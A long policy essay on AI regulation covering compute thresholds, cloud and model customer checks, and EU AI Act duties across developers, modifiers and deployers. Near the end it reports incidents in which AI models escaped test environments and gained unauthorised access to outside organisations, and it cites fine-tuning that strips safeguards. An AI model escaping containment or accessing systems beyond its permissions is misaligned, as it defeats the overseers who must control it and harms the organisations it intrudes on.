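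Outsiders usually can't begin to work out who supplied a capability, because commercial developers don't disclose their training data. They have a better chance when a system retrieves documents while answering, since it can then list what it retrieved. Some non-profit projects also publish all their training data, which other researchers can search.

Suppose a university team discusses an unpublished finding with a chatbot, and the company behind the chatbot later announces that its own AI agents have made the same discovery. Dated chats could show when the team had the finding, but not whether it influenced the agents. To determine that, an investigator would need the company's training data and the instructions its staff gave the agents. The two groups may have made the discovery independently, in which case either group would have made it without the other. Scientists would still care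 who was first, and dates could settle that even if the question of who contributed has no answer.

### Counting operations instead

Lawmakers who can't measure a capability or divide it among its suppliers have mostly turned to training compute. A developer can calculate it in advance. A common approximation is six operations for every parameter (an individual weight) and every token of training text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about

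6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the AI Act, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the stricter duties apply.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider test results, the tools the model can use, and how many people and businesses use it. The EU therefore uses compute to decide who must come forward first, but officials can then add models below the threshold or exclude models above it.

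California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss very capable models. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes post-training. Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. If so, California would cover Anthropic as a developer of frontier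 models, but many of the company's strong models would not count as frontier models.

Algorithmic progress explains much of the gap, and Ho and colleagues estimated how fast it moves. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining scores from 38 benchmarks, then related each model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, based on three families of Llama models, is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

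At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, so a level of capability that took 10^26 FLOP then would take slightly more than 10^25 now. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, because the three Llama families gave quite different values of k. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, whose training compute doesn't reflect the work that went into their teachers. But Anthropic's figures fit rapid progress much better than no progress.

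Inflation has made the $10,000 threshold for cash reports stricter, whereas better algorithms let increasingly capable models stay under a fixed compute threshold.

### A first filter, and where to set it

One alternative is to measure the model after pre-training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Developers can measure this loss before reinforcement learning begins. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that it can give early warning of abilities no test has yet revealed.

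Kaplan objects that a limit based on loss would sometimes stop the wrong model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. A company could also make its loss look worse with little harm to its business, since customers don't buy a model for its loss. To make a finished model look weak on capability tests, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Kaplan has a commercial interest in which limit the industry adopts, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 uses a competitor's models and is hard to dismiss.

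Capability tests are a better basis than training compute for deciding how dangerous a finished model is. They are a poor way to decide which of several thousand developers an authority should look at, because good elicitation takes skilled people and time, and a test can't begin until the model exists. Compute is useful at this earlier stage because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check that figure against chips, electricity and cloud bills. Unlike a test result, the figure doesn't depend on how hard a tester tried. A company can reduce it by training less, but the model will also be weaker unless the company's methods improve.

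A filter of this kind should let through few dangerous models, even if it catches some harmless ones that testers then clear, which is a reason to set the line low. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes roughly this position in remarks reported by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that Anthropic regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, that this line would miss capable models, and that since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic expects the lower line to catch more of its own models than most competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

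David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the objection that it would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. Sacks put the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that this estimate was too high for most of its models. Companies usually keep these numbers secret, so even people close to policy have been guessing. A compute threshold can work only if developers have to report how much compute they use.

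Sacks's worry about start-ups is more serious. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the prediction that a bill with this threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As chips get cheaper, more small companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations, and most of their models will be well behind the frontier by then. Lawmakers can deal with much of this by adding a test of company size, and SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company can also train a dangerous model, especially if algorithms keep improving at close to the estimated rate, so an authority would still need the power to designate a model that neither test covers.

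## Identifying the customers of computing power and restricted models

If a developer rents its chips, regulators don't have to rely on the developer's own figure for training compute, because the cloud company counts the hours to bill for them. The bill records a transaction between named parties, so researchers and officials have proposed that cloud companies identify their customers as banks do. Some AI companies have also begun to check the identity of people who want to use their most dangerous models.

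### Checks by companies that rent out chips

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how this could work in the United States. A cloud company would add up the operations that each customer's chips perform, and customers above a threshold would have to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the compute behind the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated 50 million dollars to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. The cloud company would get warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the check.

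The customer gives the cloud company much the same details it would give to open a bank account, along with a list of its directors and the nationalities of its key staff and owners. It also explains in general terms what it wants the chips for. The cloud company checks the details against government registers and records which customers it accepted and refused. It also watches for changes, such as a customer that planned to run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

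Cloud companies would report to the government only the minority of large customers that match a "high-risk" profile, for instance because they are on a sanctions list, have strong ties to a country of concern, have unclear funding, or want far more compute than the leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a company to stop serving a customer that broke the rules. Egan and Heim also want substantial fines. Few banks complied with their own reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

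### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for frontier models, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The run takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

or 145 days on 20,000 chips. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, the developer would pay about 139 million dollars. If each chip draws 700 watts, the chips alone need 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American homes use on average.

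Customers who place an order this large are not anonymous to the seller. Egan and Heim point out that they have to request so many chips in advance, that sales staff usually negotiate the contract, and that the seller may already investigate whether the customer can pay. Developers also want the chips in one large cluster with fast connections. Developers' experiments increase the size of the order, since total use during development can be two to four times that of the final run.

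The small number of buyers also helps. Egan and Heim expect most cloud customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. A cloud company would therefore have few borderline cases and could examine each large customer properly.

### How a large run can escape notice

A developer can get around the count by splitting its order. If it rents 4,000 chips from each of five companies, each company counts 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20% of a 10^26 threshold, and none gets even the first warning. Splitting slows pre-training, because the chips exchange data constantly and connections between data centres are worse than those inside one. It slows reinforcement learning less, because machines in different places can run practice tasks separately and send back the results.

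The five sellers could compare their customer lists, but competition law may restrict what rivals tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This method would miss a developer that used a different shell company with each seller. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected the new federal register of company owners to help identify such developers, but FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from it in August.

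Some developers don't need to rent computing power. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, so no outside seller records the hours used. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies should keep similar records of their own use, but a regulator would then rely on the developer's figures again.

Cheaper training is a bigger problem in the long run. If the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 69 million chip-hours to train today will take about 1.9 million in two years. A company could train it on 1,000 chips in 80 days for less than $4 million, and an order of that size attracts much less attention. Officials can lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then no longer have only a few customers to check.

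The scheme also doesn't help against a criminal who only wants to run a finished model. A single server with eight chips is enough for many open-weight models, and the cloud company has thousands of customers who rent that much.

### American rules since 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including small ones. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the duties extended to foreign resellers. Cloud companies would also have to report transactions with foreigners that could lead to a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The proposal didn't cover American customers, but companies would still need some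 information from every customer to determine which ones were foreign.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists the proposal as not finalised. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025. Since then, the Commerce Department has approached the problem mainly through export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to certain countries.

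According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that those controls did not cover renting out computing power over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies this kind of access.

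Congress has considered two bills. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still arguing for it in June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The next day, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Like banks, cloud companies would probably report little unless required to.

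BIS acted without waiting for either bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies when a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. Data centres that already provided significant compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

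"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips can calculate. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. It is also based on capacity instead of total operations, so a data centre can apply it before the customer uses any computing power. The count includes linked data centres that share work, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting an order between one company's sites.

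To comply, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, which shell companies make difficult. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, had already made this check explicit for some exports. It requires recipients of certain chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users, and it requires applicants to list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

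These controls apply to computing power, not to the models trained with it. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also created an export classification for model weights. In some cases, cloud companies were supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it trained, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and last month removed most of it, including the classification for weights.

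### Checks on the users of restricted models

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). What a customer can do with the model therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic has approved them.

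Anthropic initially considered its first Mythos model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). In June, the company released Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had the earlier model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that safeguards were meant to stop ordinary programmers from using Fable 5 to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Software passed such prompts to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, so an unapproved user could still get an answer. The software also rerouted prompts that looked like attempts at distillation, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). The safeguards caught innocent questions too, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page links to a later change that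 substantially reduced false positives in biology.

OpenAI has published more about how it checks customers. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (now called Daybreak), began in February with automated identity verification. In April it added tiers for customers who provide further evidence that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and other know-your-customer checks.

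Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key holding a secret that nobody can copy, according to OpenAI's help page. Criminals trade stolen ChatGPT passwords, but a password alone doesn't open an account protected by a key. The owner can still lend someone the key.

OpenAI's Daybreak approval has two levels, Blue and Red. With Blue approval, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red approval. An organisation that wants to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval and must connect from an internet address on OpenAI's list.

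OpenAI refuses applicants under 18, people in regions where Daybreak isn't available, and anyone who fails verification. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also acknowledges on its help page that its verification process had a technical error. It removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

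### What the seller learns

| | Cloud company renting out chips | AI company offering a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The company and its owners, if the documents are honest | The person or organisation, if the documents are honest |
| Amount | Chip-hours, from the bill | Number and length of requests |
| Activity | Clues, such as how the chips are connected | Prompts and answers, for as long as the company keeps them |
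| Purpose | What the customer says | What the customer says, and hints in the prompts |
| Afterwards | Nothing, once the customer moves the trained model elsewhere | Nothing, once the customer copies the answer |

A cloud company often can't tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, because both can take many chips. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim think the type of cluster, its network and the number of chip-hours may be enough to prompt further questions. But an official might learn that a named company bought 69 million chip-hours without learning whether its model is used to design medicines or attack banks.

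An AI company can read a customer's prompts, but they don't establish the customer's purpose either. Suppose a consultant with Daybreak access asks a model to find flaws in software that a hospital uses. OpenAI limits such requests to systems that the customer owns, operates or has permission to test. OpenAI can check the consultant's passport, but checking permission for every request would be much harder. If the model finds a flaw, its answer is the same whether the consultant reports the flaw to the manufacturer or sells it to a criminal.

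A verified name is still useful after an attack and may deter some people. It probably won't deter foreign intelligence services, which can give a recruit genuine documents and a plausible employer.

### Cost, privacy and exclusion

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect compute checks to cost far less because few customers would be affected, and those customers already have ownership documents ready for their banks. For example, if a cloud company spent $100,000 investigating the customer with the $139 million order, this would add less than 0.1% to the price. The 2024 proposal is harder to defend on cost because it also covered small accounts. Strict American checks could also send customers to foreign clouds, so Egan and Heim want an international body similar to the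 Financial Action Task Force.

On privacy, Egan and Heim reply that a cloud company needs only identity documents and the usage data it already collects for billing, and never has to see a customer's code or data. This is convincing for a company that spends 139 million dollars on a training run, but less so for individual users of AI models, who give up more privacy. WinBuzzer reports that Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' traffic for 30 days, which businesses had to consider before adopting it. Thieves also want identity documents. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had used for age checks. An AI company can reduce this risk by deleting the photo after the check and keeping only the name and the result. It has a better reason to keep prompts for a short time, since misuse may become apparent only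 after several conversations.

The hardest objection to answer is that identity checks exclude legitimate users. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and many security researchers have no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic and OpenAI can reply that these people may still use the general models, which are enough for most work. But a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need exactly the help that the safeguards block, while attackers can run an open-weight model without identifying themselves. AI companies could accept other evidence, such as a record of fixing security flaws in public projects, and have a person review each refusal. OpenAI has a reason not to explain its checks, since fraudsters would learn from the explanation, but without one an honest applicant cannot find out what went wrong and correct it.

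## Dividing legal duties among developers, modifiers, integrators and users

Checking a customer's identity doesn't determine whether the seller or the customer must test the product, warn people about its faults or take it off the market. For most goods, the law gives these duties to the manufacturer, who decides what the product is for. But the company that trains a general-purpose model may never find out what other companies build with it.

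Suppose a six-person company in Lyon rents access to a large developer's model and builds a chatbot for recruitment agencies. At first the chatbot only answers applicants' questions about vacancies. A year later the company adds a feature that scores applicants' replies, and the agencies start inviting only people with high scores. People who took time off to raise children turn out to score lower than others with the same qualifications. The developer, the Lyon company and the agencies all contributed to this, and the law has to define what each should have done beforehand.

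### Products without a fixed purpose

Product rules usually start from an intended purpose. The maker of a lift states how many people it carries, tests it with a heavier load and tells the building's owner how to maintain it. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from April 2021, similarly sorted AI systems by what they were for. That works for software designed to rank job applicants, but the developer of the Lyon company's model can't test it for every use a customer might think of. If legal duties depended only on intended purpose, the developer could argue that its model had none in particular, and the Lyon company would be solely responsible for a model it can't inspect.

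In 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed regulating general-purpose models directly, with requirements for risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. Engler (2022) objected in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that one language model might search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays and detect abusive posts. Good design can't guarantee that the model will be fair in all these uses, and the developer can't decide whether a particular application should exist.

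Under the final Act, from 2024, duties on AI systems still depend mainly on use, but a separate chapter gives duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its customers do with it. Most of the duties in that chapter are about information, and only providers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce risks. Legislators thus accepted part of Engler's objection. A developer must tell companies that build hiring software what they need to know about its model, but the Act doesn't require it to make the model fair for hiring.

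### Who provides a model, and what the provider owes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom the Commission treats as a provider. If a company pays a contractor to develop a model and sells it under its own name, the company is the provider. If a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository. If a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU once they first supply a model there, whether for payment or free of charge.

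A foreign developer can avoid a provider's duties by clearly excluding use and distribution of its model in the EU. If the Lyon company built such a model into its chatbot anyway, the Commission would treat the company as the model's provider, and the company would have to give the authorities an account of a training process it had never seen.

The Commission treats the threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute as only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. This is roughly the compute used to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens using the approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The Commission doesn't regard a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP as general-purpose if it can only transcribe. A model below the threshold can count if it performs an unusually wide range of tasks. The Stack reported that the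 research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

| Duty of the provider | Ordinary general-purpose model | The same, with a free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
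| Representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | No | No | Yes |

The documentation for authorities describes the model's design, training, data, computing power and energy use. The Commission's AI Office can ask for it at any time, and national authorities can obtain it through that office. The second set goes to companies that build on the model, and the provider must supply it without waiting for a complaint. According to the European Commission, it covers the tasks the model is meant for, the uses the provider forbids, the technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The Lyon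 company could learn from it that the developer never tested the model on job applications, but would have to test for itself how the model treats a gap in a CV.

Providers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, must also try to make the model misbehave and document what they find. They must protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft. According to the Commission, the incidents they must report include serious cyberattacks on the model and any case in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

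Many providers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A provider that uses other means must explain why they are adequate and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

### Open-weight models

To get the open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's licence for Llama 3 did for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer also can't demand personal data in return for access, except strictly for security.

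The Commission allows some precautions. A licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, and a developer may verify who downloads the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A developer could therefore run the kind of identity check that Anthropic and OpenAI use for restricted models and still qualify. But the licence must let people who pass the check share the model with others, so the check would cover only the first recipients.

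The Act gives two reasons for the exemptions: open models help research and business, and anyone can examine them. The second reason is weaker for the Lyon company than for a large laboratory. If the company switched to a small open-weight model, it could run as many tests as it could afford, but it would lose its right to the developer's documentation. It would have to rely on the published information about the model's abilities and limits, and that information may be brief. The exemptions don't extend to copyright because weights reveal little about the training data.

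Above the threshold for systemic risk, open-weight providers have the same duties as other providers. But unlike an open-weight provider, a company that hosts its model can respond to a serious incident by changing the safeguards for every customer the same day. If the Commission ordered a recall of an open-weight model, major European websites would probably remove it, but existing copies would remain, so nearly all useful safety work on these models has to happen before release.

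### Giving a system a high-risk purpose

The Lyon company is the provider of its chatbot, but not of the model inside it. As long as the chatbot only answers questions, the company's main duty under the Act is to make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine. Scoring applicants is a high-risk use, and adding it brings much heavier duties. The company must then manage the system's risks, check relevant data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so a person can oversee it. The agencies, as deployers, must follow the company's instructions, monitor the system, and assign a competent person to oversee it.

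An agency can also take on the heavier duties of a provider. If the Lyon company had never added the feature and an agency had itself set up the chatbot to rank applicants, the agency would have become the provider of a high-risk system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that the same applies to a deployer that sells someone else's high-risk system under its own name or substantially modifies it. This is a sensible rule for an open-ended product because the duty falls on whoever chose the high-risk use.

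None of these high-risk duties applies yet. This year's amendments postponed the rules for most stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Gao Ya reports that the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will take effect in August 2028. Until then, an applicant who lost an interview because of the score has to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

### The one-third rule

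The Lyon company might also retrain the model on old job interviews, which would make it a downstream modifier. The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does so when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is use of more than a third of the original training compute for the modification.

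For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is

3 × 10^25 / 3 = 10^25 FLOP

A modifier that uses 10^23 FLOP has used a hundredth of that, so it would normally not become a provider, even if the modified model behaves very differently. The fraction is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant, but a modifier this far below the threshold has little reason to expect that.

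The rule in effect measures how much new material the model has seen. If training takes about six operations per parameter and token, a model with N parameters and D tokens of original data takes 6ND operations. Retraining all of it on d further tokens takes 6Nd. The ratio is

6Nd / 6ND = d / D

so the modifier crosses the line when the new data exceeds a third of the old. A model with 300 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The modifier would need to add nearly 6 trillion tokens to become a provider. A modification of 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 56 billion tokens, or the text of some 420,000 novels, which is already far more than most companies use to adapt a model.

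Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include substitute thresholds for modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the original figure. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. Oddly, a company that modifies the model in the example with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold if the developer discloses the original compute, but above it if the company can neither find out nor estimate that figure.

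The Commission set a high threshold because it wants companies to adapt models freely. It argues that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly, will involve enough data to raise new copyright questions, and may create risks that the original provider couldn't have foreseen. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same material takes more operations. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present. A modifier that crosses it normally has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the additional safety duties for the modified model.

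The objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes what people can do with a model. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A modifier can therefore make a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack agree to do so while staying far below the Commission's compute threshold, but a company that uses a vast amount of compute to teach a model Finnish law may exceed it.

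It is also unclear who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible, although the Act doesn't require a modifier to tell that provider what it changed. The modified model may have new biases that nobody documents. The law firm sees a possible exception when the modifier sells the model under its own name. It also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications are counted together.

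The Commission is right that a low compute threshold would burden thousands of harmless projects. It could keep the one-third indicator and add another for modifications that remove safeguards from a model with systemic risk, however little compute they use. A modifier could test for this by giving the model the same set of dangerous requests before and after retraining. This test would take far less work than meeting a provider's full duties, and it would catch the most important changes.

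### What the AI Office has done since August

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The higher figure applies, so the fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below 500 million euros. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

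On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office expected providers to have their documentation ready and to have checked whether their models carried systemic risk. Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

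Two incidents from the summer have since drawn much of the attention. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

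OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal investigations may open this month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, but the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

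These cases can't show how well the Act divides duties along a chain, since OpenAI and Anthropic each developed and ran the models concerned. A new channel for complaints from downstream companies could help the Lyon company more. If the developer withholds documentation or sends something useless, the company can report this to the AI Office without paying for a lawsuit. It may hesitate, because the developer can raise its prices or end the contract.

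Critics think the AI Office is too small and too trusting. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit. In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The request is reasonable because integrators can't rely much on documents that nobody checks.

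### Who should have tested the recruitment chatbot?

The Act divides duties among the developer, the integrator and the deployer. Legislators could instead have assigned them to whoever has the most control, to the deployer alone, or to an integrator that receives the whole model.

Control is a good guide for legislators when they assign duties to roles, because the actor with the most control can prevent the most harm. But it works poorly as a rule for businesses to apply to themselves when control is split, as it is in the Lyon case. The developer controls the model's training and can close the company's account. The Lyon company writes the scoring instructions, and each agency decides whether to reject people automatically or read their applications. If the model rates parents lower under any reasonable instructions, the developer had the best chance to prevent the harm. If the company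 told the model to deduct points for every gap in a CV, the company had that chance. A court can sort this out afterwards, but the three businesses need to know in advance which of them has to run the tests.

Duties on the deployer would fall on the recruitment agencies, which meet the applicants and can see whom they reject. An agency may notice after three months that it has invited hardly any parents, which neither the developer nor the Lyon company would see. But if 300 agencies use the chatbot and a proper test for bias costs 20,000 euros, they would together spend 6 million euros on much the same test, which the Lyon company could run once. Most agencies would also lack the staff to judge the result, and they couldn't fix the model if they found a fault.

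Sharing duties along the chain lets each business do the part it is best placed to do. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Gao Ya that a single clear line of responsibility is hard to establish, and that application companies, model developers and governments must share it. The danger is that each relies on the others. Suppose the developer, the company and an agency each have a 60% chance of catching the fault, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is

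1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

If each business makes less effort because two others are also checking, and its chance of success falls to 20%, the combined chance drops to 49%. That is worse than giving the whole job to one careful business. Shared duties therefore work only if the law specifies who does which test. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that a business often can't see what happens more than a step or two away from it, so the developer may not even know that the agencies exist.

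Under Engler's alternative, a developer that wanted its model used for hiring, medicine or another high-risk purpose would have to give the integrator the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The integrator could test it without limit, remove parts of it and retrain it, and would take full responsibility for the result. Engler pointed out that developers who sell API access charge by the amount of data, which discourages extensive testing. Legislators would also not have to define a general-purpose model under this plan.

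The Lyon company would struggle to use what it received. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the company would need at least 25 chips just to load the model. Four servers with eight chips each would cost about $46,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour. The company would also need engineers who know how to examine such a model. It would have full responsibility but could only partly exercise it, which is Brown's complaint about small companies at the end of the chain.

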